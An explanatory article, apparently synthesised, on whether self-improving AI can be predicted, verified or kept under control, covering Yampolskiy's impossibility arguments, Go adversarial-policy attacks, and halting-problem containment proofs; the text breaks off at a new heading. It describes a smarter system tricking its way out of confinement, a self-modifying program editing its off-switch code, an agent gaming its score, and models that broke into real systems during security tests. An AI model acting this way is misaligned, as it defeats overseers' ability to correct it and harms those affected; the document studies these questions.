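# Whether a self-improving AI can be constrained or predicted

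## What self-improvement is and what it means to constrain or predict it

A self-improving AI is a computer system that changes its own program, or builds a new version of itself, to do its work better. The idea is almost as old as AI research, and for most of that time it was purely theoretical. The worry is that a system that kept improving would surpass human intelligence, and that the people responsible for it could then neither predict what it would do nor keep it within the limits they had set.

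The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

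Not everyone who quotes Good keeps that proviso. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) printed it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) ended his quotation just before it in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Good did not treat the problem of control as a reason to delay building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. In the same opening passage, he concedes that he cannot predict how later machines will be designed. Ultraintelligent machines will design them all, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

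Good's argument needs a premise he did not state. Yampolskiy reports a version in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued by induction that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will produce a superintelligent AI. Chalmers made explicit that this assumes a "proportionality thesis", on which every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, the series can level off well short of an intelligence explosion.

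Vinge came to the subject through fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes him recalling that he never wrote his "important" story, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer can extrapolate technology only as far as the first character who is smarter than the writer. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine in which he wrote that people would soon create minds smarter than their own, and that the difficulty already troubled science-fiction authors. Ten years later he described those authors as facing "an opaque wall across the future".

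Under the limit Campbell's letter describes, a novelist cannot write the genius's next clever remark but can still write that the genius won the argument.

### Kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for very different things, and Yampolskiy's paper separates three of them.

Self-modification is the broadest term. A system modifies itself whenever it changes its own code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), prompts or tools, whether or not the change makes it better. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to evade detection software without changing what it does. A more current example is an AI agent, a language model running in a loop with tools and memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes agents that edit their own "harness", meaning the instructions,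 tool definitions and stored notes around the model. These edits may help the agent, harm it or have no effect.

Improvement within a fixed algorithm makes a system better without changing the method of improvement. A current example is Absolute Zero, a training method covered by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. A language model invents reasoning tasks for itself, a program that executes code checks the tasks and the answers, and the model trains on the results under a fixed training rule. Yampolskiy expected processes like this to have diminishing returns. His example was a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

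Recursive self-improvement means that an AI designs and builds a better successor, which in turn builds a better one, and so on. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". He would count engineering a faster kind of memory, but not buying more memory. A usable test, from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The nearest present-day example in that survey is Hyperagents, a design in which one agent performs tasks and a second agent, which can also be edited, works to improve the first.

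It is doubtful that any system yet passes the test in full. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, classified current systems using Yampolskiy's scheme. They placed virtually all of them in the fixed-algorithm class and found no deployed system that had convincingly moved beyond it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that test well, depends on benchmarks and scoring rules that people wrote. Passing is also hard to demonstrate. Liu and colleagues point out that a series of improving agents does not establish that the ability to produce improvements has grown, because a fixed update procedure could have produced the same series.

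Recursive self-improvement can also involve more than a single program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the process can include people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, but soon found that its members had different processes in mind. One question is whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps, or when they only supply hardware and approve proposals. The answer matters for control because a person could object at any step that still needs one.

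In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. At Anthropic, its share of the code had passed 80% by May, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. No system yet builds its successor unaided, although Conitzer, using an ordinary account, got an AI to train a small and much weaker language model from scratch with a single prompt.

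### Four things an overseer might want

An overseer is the person, company, regulator, or program that must judge whether a system or a proposed change to it is acceptable. "Keeping the system under control" can mean at least four things to an overseer.

- Action prediction: saying in advance which particular thing the system will do.
- Outcome prediction: saying in advance what result its actions will bring about, without knowing the actions.
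- A guarantee: knowing that some property holds in every case, including cases nobody has tried.
- Correction: being able to change the system or stop it after it has started.

It is possible to be confident of the outcome of a program's actions without being able to predict each action. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, is an example. Anyone who could always predict its next move could have played as well as it did by making that move. Its programmers could not do this, because it played better than they did. They were still confident of the result, because they knew that the program searched for winning positions. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while fairly confident of where they will lead.

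Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how likely each legal move seems. With twenty legal moves and no insight, the observer might give each one 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer forecasts the next move identically for both machines, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

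Suppose both programs must choose from a list of legal moves drawn up by a separate routine, and the programmers have proved the routine correct. They can then guarantee that neither program will ever make an illegal move, even if they can't predict a single move it will make. They can't infer from this who will win, since RandomBlue also follows the rules and loses. Whether an operator can shut a program down depends on access to the computer running it. Someone who understands nothing about chess can cut the power in the middle of a game, but even someone who knows every move in advance can't do so if the computer is out of reach.

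Correction is probably the least demanding of the four when the system is weak, but the overseer must notice trouble in time and the system must not get around the overseer. Vinge doubted that a much faster mind would stay confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that had the side effect of setting them free. Conitzer worries about approval becoming a formality. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever go against a program that had labelled the defendant "high-risk", and he expects pushing back to be harder still when a superhuman AI vouches for an even more capable one.

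Self-modification makes all four harder to secure. The guarantee about legal moves depended on one routine, so it no longer holds if the program can rewrite that routine. The confident forecast of a win depended on knowing what the program searched for, which a rewrite could also change. If the program can edit the code that responds to the off switch, it can change what the switch does. An overseer of a self-modifying system therefore has to ask each question about both the version now running and its successors, most of which do not exist yet.

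### Specifications and checkers

The terms used to discuss guarantees come from computer science. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification means establishing that the system meets its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas ordinary testing checks only the cases somebody tried.

A checker is a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects what it is given, as a spam filter does with email. A checker is sound if it never accepts anything bad (no spam reaches the inbox) and complete if it never rejects anything good (every genuine email gets through). A filter that rejects all email is sound and one that accepts all email is complete, but both are useless. Real filters are neither sound nor complete, and their makers allow more of one kind of mistake to get fewer of the other.

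Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, carry these definitions over to systems that change themselves. Let *p* be the present system, *q* a proposed successor, and *J* a score for how good a system really is. The checker *V* outputs 1 to accept the change and 0 to reject it. Then, for every possible pair *p* and *q*:

- *V* is sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), so that it accepts only real improvements;
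- *V* is complete if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, so that it accepts every real improvement.

An overseer who cares more about safety than progress can replace "scores higher" with "is safe" and keep the rest of the scheme.

A checker that refuses every change trivially constrains a self-improving AI. It is sound, because it never approves a bad change, but it also prevents any self-improvement. People disagree about whether a checker can be sound and still approve enough good changes to be useful. Vinge thought in 1993 that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machine. Moser and colleagues prove that no checker can be both sound and complete for all possible programs.

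A specification may also only approximate what its writer wants. Nobody has an exact definition of spam, so a programmer writes an exact rule that comes close, such as "reject any message from an address on this list". A filter can provably meet that specification and still deliver spam from an address that is not on the list. The score *J* raises the same problem. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to compute, since how good a system is can depend on unlimited future behaviour. In practice, developers substitute a measurable proxy, such as the result of a fixed set of tests run for a fixed time. A checker can therefore be sound with respect to the proxy and still be wrong about *J*.

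How much this matters depends on the subject. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with a soundness guarantee, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and call the rest "judges", including language models that grade other models' work. In the literature they surveyed, systems that train on their own output do well where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrade where they can't. So far, only a judge can assess whether a system is harmless to people. An overseer without a proof has to rely on a safety assessment, which is a reasoned estimate, based on several kinds of evidence, of how likely a system is to behave safely.

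### The main positions

Some writers start from Vinge's remark that nobody can predict a system smarter than themselves, and conclude that nobody can vouch for such a system in advance. Others argue from the theory of computation that no automatic check can guarantee that every change a system might make to itself is safe. Against both arguments, some researchers propose letting a system change itself only after it has proved that the change is good, as in computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Others would not require proof, but would raise a system's abilities in stages and study each stage before allowing the next. Some would build the system from separate modules, each limited enough for people to understand and check. Still others, following what Vinge called "Intelligence Amplification", would merge people with machines so that the overseers grow more capable along with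 the systems they oversee.

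## The case that a smarter system cannot be predicted

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned Vinge's remark about fiction writers and their cleverer characters into a claim that action prediction is impossible for a machine smarter than any human. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the particular actions of such a system, even if everyone knows its final goals.

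### Yampolskiy's proof

The proof is by contradiction and takes four steps.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the machine would do.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions as the machine is as intelligent as the machine.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

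The argument works only if predicting the machine's decisions means predicting all of them. A chess beginner can foresee a grandmaster's forced recapture without being able to play at the grandmaster's level. The proof refutes the claim that a person correctly predicts the machine's action in every situation, so the person must get at least one wrong. It doesn't show how many predictions are wrong or whether any of those errors matter.

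An overseer worried about safety usually wants to know that the system will never take certain actions. Let *H* be the set of those actions. A person can know that *a*(*s*) is never in *H* while getting most individual predictions wrong. The chess programmers who proved their list of legal moves correct knew that their program would never make an illegal move, though they could not predict most of the moves it would make. So the proof of unpredictability does not rule out this kind of knowledge.

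The argument also has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Suppose the person runs a copy of the machine's program on the same inputs before the original receives them. The person then knows each decision in advance. If the copy counts as part of the person's intelligence, there is no contradiction, because the definition of superintelligence compares the machine with unaided people. If it doesn't count, making the same decisions does not make the person as intelligent as the machine, and step 3 fails. This offers little reassurance in practice, because running a copy of a dangerous system may itself be dangerous, and a system that learns from experience soon stops resembling its copy.

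Yampolskiy concedes some of this, saying that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and citing others' work on what people could still foresee. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concedes more. Its table of theorems marks the unpredictability proof as less than rigorous and adds the query "definition of superhuman?". The survey also acknowledges that the proof leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use, and raises the question of how much predictability would be sufficient. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) nevertheless reuses the proof unchanged as one step in a much larger argument.

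### Explanation, prediction and verification

That larger case is that people cannot control advanced AI at all. In their article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argue that control requires people to explain a system's choices, predict them, and verify that the explanations and predictions are right. They think people can do none of the three. In their view, nobody can explain why a present-day neural network produced a particular output, and predicting a superintelligence's choices would require matching its intelligence. People who can neither explain nor predict a system's choices also cannot verify their own conclusions about what it is planning.

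The published version of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) adds an argument that does not depend on prediction. In its example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally stops in the middle of the highway, while one with some common sense pulls onto the shoulder. A car that guesses at intentions drives to the next rest stop because it infers that the passenger needs a toilet. The last car stops at a gym without being told to, because it has decided that the passenger could use the exercise. Each car takes over more of the decision than the one before. Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control, including the power to give foolish or malicious orders, or hand it to the machine, and that neither arrangement gives them both control and safety.

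In their table, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the impossibility of explanation as unproven and uncontrollability as proved only "under degenerate conditions", meaning orders that refer to themselves, such as an order to disobey. They point out that this proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person trying to control themselves. Employers still manage to direct employees, so the proof must rule out a stricter kind of control than people ordinarily rely on. The theory of computation gives firmer support to the limits on verification, which the next section covers.

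The argument therefore depends mostly on a premise about risk, that anything short of certainty is unacceptable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks a podcast interview with Yampolskiy into numbered premises and shows how he defends this view. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and to writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He adds that people can recover from ordinary cybersecurity failures but not from extinction.

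This argument has some force because small annual risks add up. If a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. At 1% a year it is 63%. But the total need not approach certainty. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays below 2% however long the system runs. A permanent guarantee is impossible in both cases, but most people would want to know which one applies. Yampolskiy himself concluded in 2019 that people can never have perfectly safe AI but can still work towards "safer AI".

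### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the same observation as Yampolskiy but draws a more hopeful lesson, which is that people can be unsure of a smarter system's moves yet confident about the result, as Deep Blue's makers were. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

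Bits of surprise give a way to compare Deep Blue with RandomBlue, the imaginary program that picks its moves by chance. If an observer gives an event probability *p*, the surprise when it happens is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. If the observer gives each of twenty legal moves a 5% chance, any move by either program carries log<sub>2</sub>(20), or about 4.3 bits, and forty such moves carry about 173 bits. An observer who is 99% sure that Deep Blue will win the game gets about 0.01 bits when it does. If the same observer is 99% sure that RandomBlue will lose, a win for RandomBlue carries 6.6 bits.

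The forecasts of the result can differ because the 5% means different things in the two cases. RandomBlue really does choose the move at random with a 5% chance, whereas the observer gives Deep Blue's move 5% only because they can't do the calculation that would single out its choice. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect to lose sooner, because the program has probably found something good that they missed. If RandomBlue makes such a move, the observer should expect to win sooner. Surprise is also a poor measure of intelligence, since RandomBlue's moves are as surprising as Deep Blue's even though RandomBlue has no intelligence. This counts against the rule of thumb Yampolskiy suggests, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted.

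AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, provided a real example in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board, which players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. A spectator who reasoned about AlphaGo as Arbital reasons about Deep Blue would have been just as surprised, but would have raised their estimate of AlphaGo's chances.

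Yampolskiy accepts the chess example, saying that the developers of Deep Blue and similar programs could predict only that the programs would try to win. His objection is about how a system reaches its goal. In chess, any legal route to checkmate is acceptable because no bystanders can be harmed. Most real goals can be reached in many ways, and he thinks most of those ways are unsafe. Knowing that a system will cure a disease doesn't help predict what else it will do in the process. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people can grow more confident about what a system will achieve while growing less certain about how, which makes it hard to describe concrete scenarios of AI catastrophe.

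An overseer can narrow down what a smarter system might do by excluding what is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics rule out some futures. He also quotes an Arbital example in which no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But these exclusions depend on what the overseer knows. People in the tenth century could not have listed the options open to people in the twentieth, and a smarter system may likewise know facts that its overseers don't. Human psychology is more worrying than chemistry, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to persuade a person.

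### What weaker players have learned about stronger ones

Yampolskiy's third step also treats intelligence as a single scale on which any two agents can be compared. Experiments with Go programs are evidence against this, and they are also the best evidence that a weaker agent can learn something useful about a stronger one.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. While planning a move, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict likely replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

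The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players. Yet it plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat. Its one winning trick is to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only a move before the capture.

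A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The expert could not reproduce KataGo's moves well enough to play at its level, but could foresee a whole class of its mistakes.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a newer version at one setting. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network when that network used more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: the developers' added training, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a program built on a different kind of neural network. New adversaries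 beat all of them. In the table, "search" is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Program attacked | Search | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
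| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All the adversaries in the table used some version of the ring. Another adversary, not in the table, found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched less. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but they could not make a defence carry over to attacks it had not been trained on.

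These results refute the idea that a weaker observer can predict nothing about a stronger system. They are also a reason for caution about predicting outcomes. Before 2022, most people would have confidently expected KataGo to beat a player who loses to amateurs, and they would have been wrong. A system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly in situations that its makers did not think to test.

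The attackers could study a fixed target and query it as often as they liked, advantages that an overseer might lack. The overseer of a self-modifying system would have to search for weaknesses again in each successor, but some of the knowledge would probably carry over, since the weakness to rings remained after both retraining and a complete change of network.

### When the goal is unknown

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. Today's systems acquire whatever goals they have through training. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Once released with a supply of red paint, it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to seek red ground. Its behaviour in the maze was equally consistent with seeking the red square and seeking red ground. They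 conclude that appealing to a trained system's goal doesn't solve the problem of prediction, because finding out the goal already requires predicting what the system will do.

Dharna and colleagues report 26 real cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them, and many are of this kind. One game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to appear to succeed. Its developers were wrong about the result because the score they had set was a proxy for what they wanted.

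In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour alone. They assume that the agent always picks the action it expects to score highest, and that its internal model of the world correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer watched it. The question is whether the observer, who sees the actions and their results but not the model, can rule out any action in a new setting.

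Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 60% of patients recover on treatment A and 40% on treatment B, so the AI prescribes A. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had.

- For treatment A, the data show that 40% of all patients had that blood pressure and recovered. Nothing is certain about the rest, so the AI's estimate of the recovery rate in the new setting could be as low as 0.4.
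- For treatment B, the data show that 20% of all patients had that blood pressure and did not recover. The AI's estimate could therefore be as high as 0.8.

The gap between A and B could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The observer can rule out treatment B only if this worst case is above zero. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule out A either. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will prescribe, even though the AI is perfectly competent and its goal is known.

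More relevant data would change the answer. Suppose 90% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients had it and recovered on A, while 10% had it and recovered on B. The lowest estimate for A would then be 0.8. The highest for B would be 0.2, because 80% of patients had that blood pressure and failed to recover on B. The gap is at least 0.6, so the observer knows that this AI will not prescribe B. The observer can prove this without matching the AI's intelligence. The proof relies on the AI being competent, since an incompetent one might prescribe B by mistake.

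The result also depends on knowing the goal. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of recovery, one that registers a real recovery at least 90% of the time. In the original example, the two worst cases then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to real recovery, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can rule out nothing. The same happens if the new setting differs from the old one in some unspecified way. Self-modification threatens both conditions, because a successor may have a different goal as well as a different model of the world.

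### Whether prediction must get harder as intelligence grows

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that nobody could reliably predict whether even one highly intelligent system will be safe. They assume that no thinker can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. They then suppose that an algorithm can tell whether a given system will decide to do harm. They say this algorithm would have to be simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can run any procedure simpler than itself. The system could therefore run the algorithm on itself and learn its decision before it had finished deliberating, which contradicts the initial assumption.

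They offer no argument from first principles for that opening claim, and it looks too strong. A chess program that must choose from a verified list of legal moves can establish before it starts searching that its move will be legal. Constraints on a decision can therefore be certain in advance even if the decision isn't. They also consider ways around the problem, such as preventing the system from running the algorithm, or using an algorithm that is more complex than the system but not as intelligent, and think neither is promising.

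By their own account, the argument does not rule out probabilistic prediction. People regularly predict their own behavior well enough to know that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this helps much, because of a 1970 result called the good regulator theorem. They read it as requiring any system that controls another to contain a model of it, in which case a controller for a superintelligence might be as dangerous as the superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem as covering only the simplest optimal controllers, which leaves open what a controller needs if it only has to be good enough.

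*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, another essay, argues that safety demands more precision as a system becomes more capable, which may be the more serious problem. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal does little damage because it doesn't get far, but a strong one pushes the same goal to extremes, where small differences from the intended goal become large. Similarly, a one-degree error in direction puts a walker less than two metres off course after a hundred metres, but an aircraft more than seventeen kilometres off after a thousand kilometres. The essay cites a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under plausible assumptions, optimising a fixed goal that omits some of the things people care about eventually leaves them worse off than before.

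Meanwhile, the essay argues that prediction gets worse. A more intelligent agent has a better model of the world, and predicting the agent means reproducing the relevant parts of that model, which an observer with a worse model cannot fully do. The essay turns this into a second proof by contradiction, which has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's, because a model can be better overall and still be worse in places, as KataGo's was about rings. The essay also grants that good approximations may remain possible.

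The argument about precision still holds despite these objections, because it requires only that predictions need to be increasingly precise, not that prediction is impossible. It applies most strongly to a system that receives its goal once and can never be corrected. If overseers can stop and adjust the system, they need to predict its behavior only until their next chance to intervene. The essay accepts that correction allows several attempts at getting the goal right, but each attempt still requires a prediction. A related problem arises when an AI designs its own successor, because it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Research on proving that changes are safe starts from this problem.

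### Results that people could not describe

The case for outcome prediction so far depends on people being able to describe the outcome. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise a Deep Blue win, but Conitzer doubts that people could describe the outcome of every form of recursive self-improvement. When his working group failed to agree on conditions for going ahead, he thought the deeper reason was that its members were imagining three different levels of result.

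Some had in mind a stronger version of present AI, which would prove theorems and break into computers far more easily but stay mostly in the digital world. Others imagined AI that acts on the physical world by itself, running robot factories or sending space probes, while still reasoning in terms people can understand. At the third level, the AI thinks in concepts that people cannot follow. People would see the world changing without understanding what was happening, and the AI could not usefully ask for their opinion. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey, when the dog can only express a view on matters such as whether to have dinner or go to the park first.

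Some people doubt that the third level is possible because they believe human intelligence is universal, so that people could eventually understand anything, however slowly. Conitzer is unsure, and suggests that predicting is different from understanding. Aliens with no feel for Newtonian mechanics might correctly predict the result of any mechanical experiment described to them, and still never think of the wheel. If he is right, overseers could answer every question they knew how to ask about a system and still miss the possibilities that mattered. He knows of no good way to argue that one level is more likely than another.

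Developers have already failed to foresee important results with AI at the lowest level. In 2026, AI models undergoing security tests got into real computer systems outside those tests. The testers knew what task they had set but were wrong about where the models would carry it out. Anthropic, which disclosed four such cases, concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Conitzer is not sure anyone had clearly anticipated the precise nature of the year's hacking incidents, or several other recent safety failures in leading models.

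## The case that no automatic check can guarantee safety in advance

An overseer who can't foresee what a system will do could still use a program to check each proposed successor before running it. An ideal checker would read the successor's code and always accept it if it is safe and reject it if it isn't. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can always correctly answer one particular simple question about other programs, and since the 1950s that the same is true of almost any question about what programs do. Over the past ten years, several groups of researchers have applied these results to AI. The central theorems are sound, but people have often drawn conclusions from them that don't follow.

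### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops almost at once. A program that tries one set of whole numbers after another, looking for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, stops only if it finds one. Running it for a year without a result wouldn't show that it runs forever, because it might stop the next day. Until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, nobody knew that this program would run forever.

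The halting problem is to write a single program that answers this question for every program and every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can. Suppose someone had written such a program, *H*. Given the code of a program *P* and an input, *H* always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". It would then be easy to write another program, *D*, which takes the code of any program *P* and follows three steps:

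1. Use *H* to find out whether *P* halts when its input is its own code.
2. If *H* outputs "halts", loop forever.
3. If *H* outputs "runs forever", stop.

When *D* runs on its own code, it loops forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares *H* to a library catalogue that records whether each book will get a sequel. An author who looks up their own entry and does the opposite makes the catalogue wrong.

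Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question "undecidable" if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result by showing that every question about what programs compute is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever output the number 7. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its code is shorter than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

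The proof shows how a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose someone has a perfect checker for "ever outputs 7" and wants to know whether a program *T* halts on an input *I*. They write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then outputs 7 if *T* finishes. The new program outputs 7 exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so running the checker on it would show whether *T* halts. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

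### From a harm-checker to the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replace the number 7 with harm. They let *R* be an AI's program and *D* its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. They suppose there is a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if Harm reports danger and otherwise lets it run.

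The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program *T* and an input *I* and runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*, and anyone with a perfect Harm function could use it to solve the halting problem. So neither Harm nor Control can exist.

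This proves that no single program can sort all programs correctly into harmful and harmless. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and must have at least one harmful action available to it. But a system can meet both conditions and still be easy to vouch for. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, on a computer where deleting the user's files is possible. Its makers build it so that this code has no way to delete files, so they don't need to predict what each page's code will do. Browsers do have security flaws, but these come from mistakes in particular pieces of code, and Turing's theorem doesn't make them inevitable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, likewise points out that engineers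 could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricting an AI enough to verify it would defeat its purpose. Engineers already verify some restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what a useful AI needs, and the theorem does not establish it.

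The word "contained" has caused more confusion than the proof, because the paper uses it in a stricter sense than usual. In the paper, a machine is containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it wouldn't. In the terms used for checkers, the strategy must be both sound and complete. In ordinary speech, containing something only means keeping it from doing harm, and a computer that nobody ever switches on meets that standard. When Alfonseca and colleagues posted a first version in 2016, Motherboard reported that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to contain. The Max Planck Society titled its press release for the published version *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* cites the theorem in arguing that containment is "fundamentally unsolvable", but goes on to recommend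 imperfect safeguards.

In the same press release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, describes a practical problem with a checker that might never finish: the overseer can't tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain it. A simple remedy is to set a deadline and treat no answer as a rejection. If the checker never accepts a harmful program, the deadline doesn't change that, but the checker will also reject some harmless programs.

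Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the headlines did. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot settle the question.

### A successor that is bad if accepted

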